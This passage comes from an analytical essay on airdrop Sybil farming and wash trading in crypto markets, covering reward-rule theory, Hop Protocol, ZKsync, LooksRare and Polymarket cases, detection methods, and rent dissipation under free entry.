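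The formula assumes that an account's reward does not depend on anyone else. Often it does, because the project divides a fixed pot. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, analysed that case for Bitcoin, where people called miners contribute computing power and compete for a fixed reward. They proved that sharing the pot in proportion to computing power is the only rule that meets all of these conditions:

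- It never charges miners, and it pays out the whole pot.
- It ignores names and looks only at contributions.
- Nobody gains by splitting into several accounts.
- No group can make all its members better off by pooling their power and dividing the proceeds in proportion.

If the pot is instead shared in proportion to the square root of each account's power, two miners with four units each receive half. If one of them splits into four accounts of one unit, that miner's share rises to two thirds and the other's falls to one third. Because the pot is fixed, the person who splits takes the extra share from the other participants. Sharing in proportion to the square of each account's power removes the gain from splitting but encourages miners to pool.

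The theorem assumes that miners care only about their average reward. In Bitcoin a single miner wins the whole reward for each block, so miners who dislike risk may pool anyway to even out their income. An airdrop can avoid this by paying each account its exact share. Chen and colleagues show that proportional sharing then keeps all the properties listed above, even for people who dislike risk.

A linear rule removes the reason to open a second account, but a farmer can still gain by padding the activity on the first. Miners have to pay for computing power and cannot use the same machine twice at once, whereas users can often produce transactions or volume for very little. Messias and colleagues recommend that rewards scale with the costs users incur. If the measured cost is the transaction fee and the project pays back less than the whole fee, neither splitting nor padding makes a profit.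 The project is then offering a discount, though, and Messias and colleagues are unsure whether discounts attract people as well as an airdrop does.

### Why help for small users also helps farmers

Designers have good reasons to prefer concave or capped rewards. Airdropped tokens often carry votes on the project's future, usually one vote per token, and Messias and colleagues warn that large grants can concentrate those votes among a few holders. Projects that want a broad community also prefer small grants to many people over large grants to a few.

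An anonymous rule, meaning one based only on each account's activity, cannot favour small users without also favouring people who pose as several small users. Ten people who bridge $3,000 each leave the same ten totals as a farmer who bridges $3,000 from each of ten accounts, so the rule must pay the farmer as much as it pays the ten people combined. If that is more than one account would receive for bridging $30,000, the farmer gains the difference by splitting.

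Farmers can even cancel the effect of a concave rule by splitting their units across accounts. Take the square-root rule from the table, with a cost of $5 per account. A farmer does best by putting one unit in each account, which earns $10 and leaves $5 after the cost. A farmer with 100 units then makes $500 from 100 accounts, and one with 10,000 units makes $50,000 from 10,000 accounts. An honest user with 10,000 units in a single account makes $995. The rule still pays small honest users more per unit than large ones, but it pays farmers in proportion to their size. The same happens under any rule if splitting is easy enough, because the farmer can find the account size y at which the profit per unit, (r(y) − c)/y, is highest and open many accounts of that size.

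Raising the cost of an account does not solve this when the reward is capped. Suppose an account costs c and receives R if it reaches the cap. A farmer will keep adding accounts as long as c is less than R, and once c is greater than R, an honest user with one account loses money too. The cost has to be higher for farmers than for honest users, but it may well be lower. Messias and colleagues describe a model by Aviv Yaish and Benjamin Livshits in which farmers qualify more cheaply than honest users but get less use out of the platform. The second difference offers some hope, because people who would have used a service anyway meet its conditions at no extra cost. In the model, a project that spends a fixed amount on every recipient can also lose an unlimited amount to Sybil accounts. Setting the total in advance and dividing it equally limits the project's loss, but whatever farmers receive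 then reduces the share of honest recipients.

In Arbitrum's 2023 airdrop, no address received more than 10,250 tokens, and the median was 1,250. *Airdrop Sybil Attack detection framework supported by machine learning* (Kaczyński and Wiącek, 2026) reports that one farmer collected 933,365 tokens, worth more than $1 million. That would have taken at least 92 addresses at the maximum, or about 750 at the median. Because the cap applied to each address, the distribution looked much more equal on the ledger than it was among people.

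Without a tight limit per address, a large recipient has less need to hide. In the airdrop by the exchange 1inch, one address received 9.75 million tokens, which was 11.66 per cent of the total and roughly 15,000 times the median. Messias and colleagues think this address probably belonged to a farming operation, partly because it had taken part in at least 12 other airdrops, but they could not identify its owner.

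A project can escape the dilemma only by learning something about who is behind the accounts, either from an identity check or from patterns in the accounts' behaviour.

### What splitting was worth at Hop

Hop Protocol runs a bridge between Ethereum and several cheaper networks. In May 2022 it announced an airdrop for past users, with 33.5 million tokens set aside for people who had used the bridge. Luo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms*, reconstructed the rule. An address qualified if it had made at least two transfers with a combined volume of at least $1,000. Its reward in dollars was

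R = 330.4883 × early-use multiplier × volume multiplier × $0.1321

The first number is the base amount of tokens, and the last is the token's price when it launched on 9 June 2022. The volume multiplier was 1 for a total of $1,000 to $2,000 bridged, 2 for $2,000 to $3,000, and 3 for $3,000 or more, so bridging beyond $3,000 earned no extra tokens.

Suppose a person has $30,000 of volume to divide and an early-use multiplier of 1. The rewards, before fees, are as follows.

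| Accounts | Volume per account | Volume multiplier | Reward per account | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | 3 | $130.97 | $130.97 |
| 3 | $10,000 | 3 | $130.97 | $392.92 |
| 10 | $3,000 | 3 | $130.97 | $1,309.73 |
| 30 | $1,000 | 1 | $43.66 | $1,309.73 |

Ten accounts earn ten times as much as one for the same volume. Splitting that volume across thirty accounts earns no more than ten, because at the thresholds the rule is exactly linear up to $3,000. The whole incentive to split therefore comes from the cap. Thirty accounts would also need at least sixty transfers instead of twenty, so a farmer who knew the rule would have stopped at ten.

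The early-use multiplier does not change this comparison if all the accounts start at the same time. Luo and colleagues say the multiplier fell from 2 to 1 between June 2021 and April 2022, but they also list addresses with multipliers as high as 2.6. At 2.6, the ten accounts would have earned about $3,400 and the single account about $340.

A person could produce $30,000 of volume with less than $30,000. The Defiant's *Hop Protocol To Launch DAO and Airdrop Tokens To Early Users* points out that a user could reach the $1,000 minimum by bridging a smaller sum back and forth. A farmer could then send the same money to the next account and repeat the process. Douceur found this weakness in tests that do not check all accounts at the same time. Farmers seem to have done something similar. Luo and colleagues searched 150 groups of addresses that users had reported to Hop as Sybils for chains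 of transfers in which nearly the same sum moved on within 30 minutes. In 74 of the groups, more than half of the addresses took part in such chains. The chains became much more frequent in December 2021 and January 2022, when the press was reporting rumours of coming airdrops.

Hop set the $1,000 minimum in response to splitting, and it hurt small users. Hop's founder, Chris Whinfrey, said that there were "way too many Sybil attackers in the $500 to $1000 range", according to The Block's *Ethereum bridge Hop Protocol unveils token and airdrop for early users*. He said that if Hop had included that range, only the bot farms would have received a good reward. An honest person who had bridged $900 got nothing from the bridge users' share, because their account looked too much like a farmer's on the ledger.

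Sybil accounts were common even above the minimum. Hop identified 10,253 of them before announcing the airdrop. Bankless' *Alpha Alert* reports that 43,058 addresses qualified after Hop removed these accounts, whereas The Defiant includes them in the 43,058. Hop therefore classified either 19 or 24 per cent of the addresses that met the basic criteria as Sybils, depending on which report is right.

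#### The farmers' expected profits

Luo and colleagues also estimated what the 150 reported groups stood to gain. The groups contained 3,551 addresses, or about 24 each. For each address, they calculated the reward under Hop's rule and subtracted the bridge and transaction fees it had paid. The expected profit was positive for 104 groups, or 69.3 per cent. Most groups' profits were below $10,000, though a few would have received more than $40,000 in rewards. In most groups, the average reward per address was no more than $200.

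These profits are estimates of what the farmers could have made at the launch price if nobody had caught them, not counting their time. Hop disqualified the addresses from the bridge users' share, so the farmers paid the fees and received none of that reward. Some still received tokens for supplying liquidity, which Hop rewarded by amount and duration without screening for Sybils.

Even then, 46 groups would have lost money, probably in part because they had to guess the rule. The ten addresses with the highest expected rewards had each bridged at least $5,500, and one had bridged more than $85,000, although $3,000 would have earned the same volume multiplier. Every transfer beyond that point cost fees and brought no extra reward. A farmer who had seen the rule in advance would have stopped just above a threshold, so announcing the criteria late probably made farming Hop much less profitable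 than the arithmetic in the table suggests. But some of the fees may not have been wasted, because activity on the networks that Hop connects could also count towards other airdrops.

The sample may not represent farmers in general either. It consists of groups that other users noticed and reported, so the most careful farmers are the least likely to be in it. Those farmers could have profited more, since they would have kept their tokens, or less, if they spent more on making their accounts look different. In *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops*, an early study of Hop, Liu and Zhu (2022) note that farmers generally run their accounts with bots, and that even those who work by hand tend to repeat the same actions to save effort.

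### A fake airdrop on ZKsync Era

With enough automation, one farmer can run thousands of accounts. In the summer of 2023, ZKsync Era, a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum, had no token of its own, but many people expected an airdrop. On 10 September, a community manager known as Lingland drew attention to 21,877 wallets that appeared to belong to one person, as Haig reported in *zkSync Airdrop Farmer Deploys 21,877 Wallets*. The farmer had sent them small sums of ether, Ethereum's currency, to pay for transactions.

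Messias and colleagues later reconstructed the operation, which ran from 23 to 31 July and used more than 20,000 accounts. The farmer created a worthless token called Gemstone and sent 99.53 per cent of its supply to these accounts in an apparent airdrop. The accounts then traded the token on an exchange the farmer had also built, using code that was not public. On the ledger, this looked like thousands of people claiming a token and selling it. Trading through the exchange also let the accounts avoid dealing with one another directly.

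The evidence that one person controlled all these accounts is unusually strong, because thousands of independent recipients would be very unlikely to send their tokens to the same address. About 95 per cent of the distributed tokens went through the farmer's fake exchanges, and nearly all of those reached a single address one transfer later.

This case adds a fixed cost to the splitting formula. If F is the cost of writing the token, the exchange and the software that operates the wallets, then k accounts that each receive R are worth k·(R − c) − F. A high F discourages someone with ten accounts but hardly matters to someone with 20,000, so automation favours a few very large farmers over many small ones. The running cost, c, stayed low because the farmer traded only with itself and lost little more than network fees. If each of the 21,877 wallets had qualified for Hop's minimum reward of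 about $44, the farmer would have received roughly $955,000.

It is unclear whether the plan worked, because this farmer was guessing too. According to Kaczyński and Wiącek, ZKsync eventually judged activity up to 24 March 2024 and required an address to meet at least one of seven criteria. These included using at least ten non-token contracts and swapping ten different tokens. Trading one token on one exchange would have met neither. The size of the reward also depended on how much an address had bridged to the network and how early, which would have counted against wallets that held only small sums.

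The extent of splitting across ZKsync as a whole is harder to estimate. Haig reported that the network had handled 29.6 million transactions in 30 days, almost as many as Ethereum's 30.2 million, but cautioned that much of this might not be organic. Kaczyński and Wiącek marked 76 per cent of the ZKsync accounts they analysed as Sybils. That figure does not estimate the share across the whole network, because their method starts with clusters of accounts linked by ether transfers, where one would expect to find Sybils. One person also labelled the real clusters used to train the model, classing 1,014 as Sybil and only 38 as normal. When Kaczyński and Wiącek compared their results with ZKsync's official list, they found that 342 of the addresses they had marked had received tokens. These could belong to farmers ZKsync had missed or honest users the method had misjudged.

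## Trading with oneself to collect rewards for volume

The ZKsync farmer built a private exchange so that thousands of accounts could trade a worthless token with one another. Anyone with two accounts can do much the same on a public exchange with an asset that other people want. This is called wash trading, which means trading with oneself or a partner so that the exchange records volume while ownership does not really change. In the United States, the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936 prohibits it. Some crypto marketplaces nevertheless paid users for volume, which wash trading could produce very cheaply.

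### Deceiving a buyer or collecting a reward

Some wash traders want to mislead buyers about prices. *A Game of NFTs* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2023) describes three accounts that passed one NFT around in a circle on OpenSea, at the time the largest NFT marketplace, and raised its recorded price from 0.66 to 12.5 ether. The owner, who had bought it for 0.99 ether, sold it to an outsider for 14.85 and made more than $44,000 after about $3,457 in fees. This scheme needs a victim who takes the recorded sales as evidence of the NFT's worth, so it is closer to fraud than to gaming.

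Wash trading an NFT to sell it to an outsider at a profit is also unreliable. On three marketplaces without volume rewards, La Morgia and colleagues found 4,126 cases in which an outsider bought the NFT after the wash trading. Only 50.4 per cent of these made a profit after fees. The researchers call such schemes hazardous, but the profitable cases gained an average of 1.72 ether and the others lost an average of 0.65, which implies an average profit of about half an ether per sale. In another 7,564 cases no outsider bought the NFT, and some of these were presumably failed attempts to sell it.

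Other wash traders only want a reward for trading, so they don't need anyone to believe the price. The reward can be something other than a token. In the OG:Crystals collection, an NFT gains new features each time it is sold, which may make it more valuable. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dark Side of NFTs* that two accounts had traded one of these NFTs 24 times within nine hours at almost the same price.

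When the reward is a token, wash trading hurts the people who hold it. The project creates new tokens, which dilute theirs, and receives in return volume that involved no customers. If the reward pool is fixed, honest traders lose too, because the wash trader takes part of what they would have received. The false volume may also mislead people who take it as a sign of popularity, but the wash trader's profit does not depend on that.

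### LooksRare's rule and the break-even condition

LooksRare, an NFT marketplace, opened on 10 January 2022 as a rival to OpenSea. Each day it divided a pool of its own token, LOOKS, among traders in proportion to their trading volume. It also charged a 2 per cent fee on sales and passed the fees to people who staked LOOKS by locking their tokens in a contract.

As with other linear rules, traders gain nothing by splitting their volume among more accounts, but they can inflate it by trading with themselves. A wash trader needs a second account only to take the other side of each trade.

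Suppose LOOKS sells for p dollars and b is in dollars. Each dollar of volume then earns pc/b dollars. Let f be the marketplace fee as a fraction of the price, s the trader's share of all staked LOOKS, g the cost of gas (the fee for using the blockchain) for one trade, and v the price at which the NFT changes hands. A wash trade pays if

pc/b > f(1 − s) + g/v

The left side is the reward per dollar of volume. The right side is the marketplace fee, less the part that returns to the trader through staking, plus gas per dollar of volume. Gas does not rise with the price of the NFT, so a trader can make gas per dollar negligible by trading at a very high price. The trader needs capital to do this but spends little of it, because the buyer and the seller are the same person.

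The condition treats total volume, b, as fixed, but b rises when other people also trade with themselves to collect rewards. A trader also has to guess what b will be by the end of the day and what LOOKS will be worth when the tokens arrive. La Morgia and colleagues suggest that some schemes lost money because traders guessed one or the other wrong.

X2Y2, another marketplace, also paid traders in its own token later in 2022, so its users faced the same kind of calculation.

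### Eight trades of one NFT

In the best-documented case, two accounts on LooksRare traded the same NFT eight times in less than an hour, for a total volume of 5,733.884 ether. They paid 114.65 ether in fees to LooksRare and 0.356 ether for gas, including the gas to claim their reward. The reward was 388,641 LOOKS, worth about $1,492,600 at the time.

Ether cost about $3,373 when the pair claimed their reward. At that price, their volume was worth about $19.3 million, the marketplace fees about $386,700 and the gas about $1,200. After fees and gas, the reward left them a profit of roughly $1,104,700. Each dollar of volume cost them 2.0 cents and earned them 7.7 cents in new tokens.

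La Morgia and colleagues write that the price fell with each sale, from 930.314 ether in the first to 690.314 in the last, but eight such sales would total at least 5,762 ether, which is more than the volume they report. The discrepancy is small, and the reported fees exactly match a 2 per cent charge on the reported volume, so it hardly affects the profit.

### How often the rewards covered the costs

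To find such cases, La Morgia and colleagues looked for NFTs that returned to an account that had already owned them. They counted a case as wash trading only if they had further evidence, such as one account having funded the participants or collected their money afterwards. They found 12,413 cases on Ethereum up to 18 January 2022, with a total volume of $3.4 billion.

LooksRare accounted for 97 per cent of that volume but only 534 of the NFTs involved. Volume averaged about $6.2 million per NFT on LooksRare and $7,500 on OpenSea. We would expect such a gap if the motives differed, since traders collecting volume rewards can name any price, but those hoping to fool a buyer need a believable one.

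La Morgia and colleagues could calculate the profit or loss for 457 cases of self-trading on LooksRare. Of these, 365 (80 per cent) made a profit, averaging about $1.06 million. The other 92 lost only $3,374 on average. On Rarible, an older marketplace that also distributed tokens by trading volume, 107 cases made a profit and 6 lost money.

These success rates are probably too high. They leave out 75 cases on LooksRare and 76 on Rarible in which nobody claimed the reward, perhaps because claiming would have cost more than the tokens were worth. Counting all of those as failures would lower the rates to about 68 per cent on LooksRare and 57 per cent on Rarible. The calculation also counts all the tokens in the accounts' next claim as rewards for the case in question, though some could be for other trades. The data end eight days after LooksRare opened, so they don't show how wash traders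 fared later.

Wash trading made up 85 per cent of LooksRare's volume, so if the proportion was similar every day, honest users together received only about 15 per cent of the rewards. Those who had staked LOOKS were partly compensated, because wash traders paid around $66 million in fees, at a rate of 2 per cent, and LooksRare passed this money to stakers.

A volume reward does not always attract wash trading on the scale seen at LooksRare, even when wash trading is profitable. Rarible also rewarded volume, and the schemes that La Morgia and colleagues found there usually made a profit, but wash trading made up only 2.6 per cent of its volume.

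### Why a royalty deters more than a fee

Many NFT collections charge a royalty, a percentage of each resale that goes to the creator. The royalty and the marketplace fee look alike to an honest buyer, but a wash trader may get the fee back through staking and loses the royalty unless they created the collection.

The table applies three sets of charges to the eight trades described above, with the volume and the reward unchanged. The last column assumes, as an extreme case, that the traders held half of all staked LOOKS.

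| Charges | Profit with no stake | Profit with half of all staked LOOKS |
|---|---|---|
| 2% fee (the actual case) | $1,105,000 | $1,298,000 |
| 2% fee and 5% royalty | $138,000 | $331,000 |
| 7% fee | $138,000 | $815,000 |

A fee and a royalty of the same size cost a trader without a stake the same amount, and a royalty of about 5.7 per cent would have wiped out that trader's whole profit. For a trader with a large stake, raising the fee by five percentage points costs far less than adding a 5 per cent royalty.

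One would therefore expect wash traders to pick collections without royalties. Meebits, the collection with the most wash trading, charged none at the time. La Morgia and colleagues put its wash volume at $2.1 billion, all of it on LooksRare.

Another drawback of raising the fee is that honest traders pay it too. Once the fee is high enough to make wash trading without a stake unprofitable, the reward is only a discount on the fee, as with airdrops that refund part of users' fees.

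### Polymarket: no fee and no announced reward

LooksRare published its reward, so there is little doubt about why people wash-traded there. The motive is less clear on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2025) classifies almost 25 per cent of the shares traded there from November 2022 to October 2025 as likely wash trading, although Polymarket had not issued a token or promised anyone a reward for volume during most of that time.

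They say wash trading on Polymarket was easy or potentially worthwhile because the platform did not verify users' identities, it charged no transaction fees, and many users expected an airdrop. Without fees, f in the break-even condition is zero, so even a small chance of a reward may be enough to make wash trading worthwhile.

In one of the clusters that Sirolly and colleagues found, 1,028 wallets traded $407 million, almost entirely in sports markets, and lost $511 in total. That is about $1.26 per million dollars of volume, compared with $20,000 in fees at LooksRare. The researchers traced the network's capital to a single wallet, which had sent roughly $5,000 to each of six others. The main risk for such traders is that a stranger accepts one of their orders before their own second account does, leaving them with a real bet on the outcome.

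Traders could generate volume with little capital by trading shares that were almost worthless. Polymarket reported the number of shares traded but put a dollar sign in front of it, so a share that cost a tenth of a cent added $1 to the displayed volume. Fortune (2024) reported that Inca Digital, a crypto research firm, had found about $1.75 billion of trading in the US presidential market, while Polymarket showed $2.7 billion. A market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election became the fifth largest on Polymarket by number of shares, although only $2.6 million changed hands. Sirolly and colleagues flag 98.5 per cent of its volume as likely wash trading.

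Their overall estimate also counts shares. It does not mean that a quarter of the money traded on Polymarket was fake.

#### How the network method works

A search for two accounts that trade back and forth would miss many wash trading schemes. In one, 95 shares passed through a chain of 985 trades among 16 wallets. In another, about 1,200 wallets bought and sold overlapping lots for five days. Sirolly and colleagues therefore look for wallets that usually close their positions instead of waiting for the outcome, and that trade mostly with other wallets that do the same. Wash traders close their positions early to free their money for the next trade.

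Each wallet starts with a score x⁰ between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of its volume in markets where it closed a position at least once. The method then updates all the scores repeatedly, using a formula that *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a later study of Polymarket prices, writes as

x ← ½(x⁰ + Bx)

For each wallet, Bx is the average score of its trading partners, weighted by how many shares it traded with each. The new score is halfway between this average and the wallet's own starting score. The updates continue until the scores stop changing.

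Two hypothetical wallets that trade only with each other and always close their positions both start with a score of 1 and stay there. A market maker, who earns money by standing ready to buy and sell, may also close every position and start at 1. If its customers all keep their shares until the event is decided, they start at 0. When the market maker and these customers trade only with one another, the customers' scores settle at 1/3 and the market maker's at 2/3, well below the wash traders' score of 1.

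Finally, the method chooses a cut-off between 0.8 and 0.99 for each market, picking the one that leaves the least trading between wallets above it and wallets below it. It then flags trades in which both wallets are above the cut-off. If every possible cut-off leaves too much trading between the two groups, it flags nothing in that market.

#### How far to trust the estimates

Measured this way, wash trading began to rise in July 2024 and reached nearly 60 per cent of weekly volume in December. It fell below 5 per cent by May 2025 and rose again to about 20 per cent in early October, just before the data end. Over the whole period, it made up 45 per cent of volume in sports markets and 3 per cent in markets about cryptocurrencies.

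Nobody has a list of true wash trades to check these figures against, so Sirolly and colleagues assembled 18 clusters of suspicious wallets from other evidence, such as direct transfers of money and similar names. One cluster consisted of 200 wallets whose names all began with "MAY". In 14 of the 18 clusters, the method flagged more than 90 per cent of the trading within the cluster. It missed one cluster entirely because the wallet at its centre always kept at least 3,000 shares, and so never closed its position while it was wash trading.

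That check measures how much wash trading the method misses, but not how often it flags honest traders. The evidence on false flags is indirect. Among wallets that closed positions, 44 per cent of those with high scores typically did so in under a minute, compared with 6 per cent of those with low scores. The method does not use timing, so this difference gives it some independent support. However, fast automated traders also close positions quickly. The overall estimate depends on the cut-off, and is 18 per cent with a fixed cut-off of 0.99.

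Other studies report much lower numbers, but most of the difference comes from what they count:

- *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counts only trades that a wallet makes with itself or that two wallets quickly reverse. It finds a wash share of 0.97 per cent in the median market and calls this a lower bound. The median is also a poor guide to the total. Sirolly and colleagues detect wash trading in fewer than 10 per cent of markets, so their own median would be zero.
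- *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) sets aside buyers who do most of their trading with very few partners. These are 17.7 per cent of wallets but account for only 3.9 per cent of the money paid. A wallet that spreads its trades over hundreds of accomplices would pass this test, and counting money gives little weight to trades in nearly worthless shares.
- *Whether Is Not When* applies the network method to a different selection of markets and flags 13.8 per cent of shares.

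*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* also raises the more substantial objection that a prediction market offers different incentives from ordinary token exchanges, where wash trading can help an exchange climb in the rankings or earn a trader rebates. This is a good reason not to assume that Polymarket resembles those exchanges. The objection is weaker if traders expected an airdrop, which would reward them for volume in much the same way.

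The amount of wash trading in the presidential election market remains in dispute. According to Fortune, Chaos Labs, another research firm, concluded that about a third of the market's volume was probably wash trading. The network method flags none of that volume, but this does not show that the market was clean, because no cut-off separated the two groups of wallets well enough.

Wash trading on Polymarket was clearly extensive in late 2024. Hundreds of wallets traded millions of dollars almost entirely with one another and finished within a few dollars of zero, which is hard to explain innocently. The peak share of volume that was wash trading is much less certain, and could differ noticeably from 60 per cent.

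#### The motive, and the token

Sirolly and colleagues describe the expected airdrop as a potential incentive, but they do not claim to know why these people traded. Fortune (2025) reports that they suggested customers may have acted independently, hoping to receive a token, and they do not accuse the company. Wash traders may also have wanted to draw attention to a particular market, because Polymarket's home page ranked markets by their volume over the past day.

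The fall in spring 2025 could mean that Polymarket took action, or that wash traders had learned to avoid the habits the method looks for. The rise in October coincided with news about a token. Polymarket's founder hinted that month at one called POLY, and on 24 October the company's chief marketing officer confirmed both the token and an airdrop, to follow the launch of a US app, according to The Block's *Polymarket CMO confirms POLY token and airdrop plans* (2025). But the number of new wallets had started to climb in mid-September, before the founder's hint. Rumours of a token predated both, so airdrop farming remains the most plausible explanation, though the timing does not prove it.

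In January 2026, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues published a revised version of the study with the same main estimates and a longer discussion of airdrop farming.

ABC News' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026) reported that Polymarket had begun its return to the US market by July 2026. The token seems not to have launched by mid-October, when a Wired report summarised in Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026) still referred to "potential" token rewards. The same report described $284 million of questionable trades on an election in Ethiopia. Polymarket told Wired that it had immediately flagged the activity, investigated it and blocked the accounts, but the trading had gone on for months.

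Anyone who began wash trading in 2024 to get an airdrop was therefore probably still waiting for it two years later. The trading cost about a dollar per million dollars of volume, so they could afford to wait.

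## What changes when many people game the same rule

Whether wash trading is profitable depends on the marketplace's total volume, and a reward that pays one wash trader well will attract others, who add to that volume. A population can therefore inflate a proxy such as trading volume much further than any one member would alone.

### Entry, imitation, specialisation and crowding

A population of optimizers involves four processes that a single optimizer does not. New people start gaming a rule because it pays (entry). People copy methods that others discovered (imitation). They divide the work, so that one person writes software while another studies which projects are likely to pay (specialisation). Each new participant lowers what the others earn, for example when they share a fixed pool (crowding).

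A population's methods can improve through learning or selection. Individuals learn when they change their own methods, as when a farmer who lost money on one airdrop does something different for the next. Selection improves the average method even if no one changes their own, because people with poor methods give up or run out of money while people with good ones expand.

Selection does not require anyone to understand the rule. Suppose a project secretly plans to reward one of twenty plausible patterns of activity. A farmer who picks a pattern at random has a 5 per cent chance of being right. If a hundred farmers pick independently, the chance that at least one is right is 99.4 per cent. The winners can then afford more accounts next time, and others can copy them.

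Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, observed several of these processes among bots that profit from price differences on Ethereum's exchanges. This is arbitrage rather than gaming, but the bots competed in public for prizes that outsiders could measure. In August 2017 the researchers published a post about such trading, after running a bot that succeeded in 58 per cent of its attempts. Other bots soon outcompeted it, and most of the profitable bots in the 2019 study had joined shortly after the post. The researchers later released a tool for reducing fees, but bots came to need it to compete, so it no longer gave any of them an advantage. Selection also occurred, as some leading bots failed to update their strategies and left the market.

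### How far entry pushes volume

Suppose a marketplace divides a pool of R dollars among traders in proportion to their volume, and each dollar of volume costs f dollars in fees. If total volume is V, a dollar of volume earns R/V. Wash trading pays as long as R/V is greater than f, or in other words as long as

V < R/f

Under free entry, people keep joining as long as it pays, so V rises towards R/f. With a pool R of $1 million and a fee f of 2 per cent, R/f is $50 million.

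Traders who are large enough to affect V stop earlier, because each dollar of volume they add also reduces the reward on the volume they already have. A trader with volume v makes a profit of

R·v/V − f·v

and does best at the point where one more dollar of volume adds as much reward as cost:

R·(V − v)/V² = f

If n traders have the same costs, each supplies V/n. Substituting this for v gives

V = ((n − 1)/n)·R/f

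For the same pool and fee, the results are as follows.

| Traders | Total volume | Total fees | Profit per trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 5 | $40 million | $800,000 | $40,000 |
| 20 | $47.5 million | $950,000 | $2,500 |
| 100 | $49.5 million | $990,000 | $100 |

A wash trader alone on a marketplace would need only the smallest trade that counts to collect the whole pool. Most of the false volume in the table therefore comes from wash traders competing with one another.

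With a hundred traders, the total cost of gaming equals 99 per cent of the reward. Economists call this rent dissipation. *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* (Higgins, Shughart and Tollison) traces the idea to Gordon Tullock's 1967 argument that money spent capturing an artificially created transfer is a waste to society. How much a token project loses depends on who receives the spending. A marketplace fee goes back to the marketplace or its stakers, whereas money spent on gas or software does not.

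Raising the fee to 4 per cent would halve the false volume, but a large crowd would still spend nearly the value of the whole pool on fees. Honest traders also gain little. Suppose the fee is 2 per cent, and they supply $5 million of the $50 million in volume and would have traded anyway. They pay $100,000 in fees and receive a tenth of the pool, also $100,000, so the reward just refunds their fees.

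Bots on low-fee networks offer a partial test of this reasoning. Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, model bots that send huge numbers of transactions, hoping a few will find a profitable trade. They assume that bots enter until their expected profit is zero. On Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, these bots used 184 times as much gas at their peak in June 2025 as in March 2024, while other activity grew 11.4 times. Base had been expanding its capacity over that period. In December 2025 it introduced a minimum gas price, which it then raised in steps. By the end of February 2026, the bots' share of gas had fallen from 27 to about 10 per cent. The model predicts such a fall, but the bots' activity rose after two of the five steps, possibly because volatile prices were creating more opportunities.

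### Who still makes a profit

The table assumes that everyone has the same costs. *Bitcoin* (2018) models competition between miners whose costs differ. In this model, if a competitor with cost f₂ finds it worthwhile to take part, anyone with a lower cost f₁ receives at least 1 − f₁/f₂ of the reward.

Suppose one wash trader pays 1 per cent, perhaps because part of the fee comes back through staking, and a large crowd pays 2 per cent. Total volume still approaches $50 million. The trader paying 1 per cent supplies half of it and spends $250,000 to receive $500,000, while the others spend about $500,000 to receive the same amount. Free entry has removed the crowd's profit but left the 1 per cent trader with $250,000. If everybody learns how to pay 1 per cent, volume rises towards $100 million and that profit disappears too. A trader can keep making a profit only with an advantage that others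 cannot easily copy.

Some trading bots seem to have such advantages. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) examines bots that exploit price differences between conventional crypto exchanges and those on Ethereum. Most operators tied to a single block builder, a business that assembles blocks of transactions, had median profit margins of 20 to 40 per cent. Independent operators' margins were mostly between 30 and 70 per cent.

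Entrants may also face a fixed cost, F, for studying the rule and preparing software. With equal trading costs, each of n traders earns R/n² before paying F, so entry stops when n is about √(R/F). If F is $10,000, a $1 million pool attracts ten traders. They produce $45 million of volume and spend as much as the pool pays out, with $900,000 going to fees and $100,000 to preparation. A $10,000 pool would barely cover one trader's costs, and a smaller pool would attract nobody.

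#### Spending in the laboratory

*Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2013) tested how people behave in a similar contest. Each participant could spend up to $12 on a chance of winning $10, and the chance equalled their share of the group's total spending. The theory again predicts total spending of (n − 1)/n of the prize, which is about $8.89 for a group of nine. The groups of nine spent $29.35 on average.

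Participants also learned less in larger groups. When people changed their spending between rounds, 64.9 per cent of the changes in groups of two were in the direction that would have earned more against the previous round's rivals. In groups of nine, the figure was 49.2 per cent, about the same as chance. But everyone received a fresh $12 budget in each of the ten rounds, so people who played badly never ran out of money, and there was no selection to make up for the slow learning. Farmers who lose real money can go broke or quit, so their overspending would probably be less persistent.

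Outside the laboratory, economists have often puzzled over the opposite pattern, in which lobbyists spend very little compared with what they stand to gain. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) offers an explanation for both patterns. If people value each extra dollar less as they win more, they compete fiercely over small prizes and less fiercely over large ones. When contestants divide the prize, the relevant amount is each person's share, which may be small in a crowded airdrop even if the pool is enormous.

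### Bots that bid for the same trade

Daian and colleagues also recorded what happened when several bots wanted to make the same profitable trade. Only the first transaction to run could make the trade, and the miners who assembled Ethereum's blocks at the time had a reason to put the highest-paying one first. The bots kept resubmitting their transactions with higher fees until a new block included the winning one. The researchers call this a priority gas auction. Unlike in an ordinary auction, the losers pay too, because miners charge for failed transactions.

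In November 2018 somebody offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. Whoever filled the order first could make about 0.79 ether, or $267. Two bots placed 85 bids in less than 14 seconds. The winning bid came after 4.9 seconds and cost 0.015 ether, about $5, leaving the winner nearly all the profit. The bots kept bidding, and 8.5 seconds later the winning bot offered a gas price that would have made the trade cost it about 0.87 ether, more than the trade was worth. How much of the profit was spent on bidding therefore depended heavily on which bid made it into the block.

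Competition consumed much less of the revenue than the free-entry result suggests. Across 138,948 arbitrage transactions, the median profit was 65 per cent of revenue, though this figure is somewhat too high because it leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Most opportunities also attracted only one bot. When bots competed, winners kept most of the revenue on average, but many made almost nothing.

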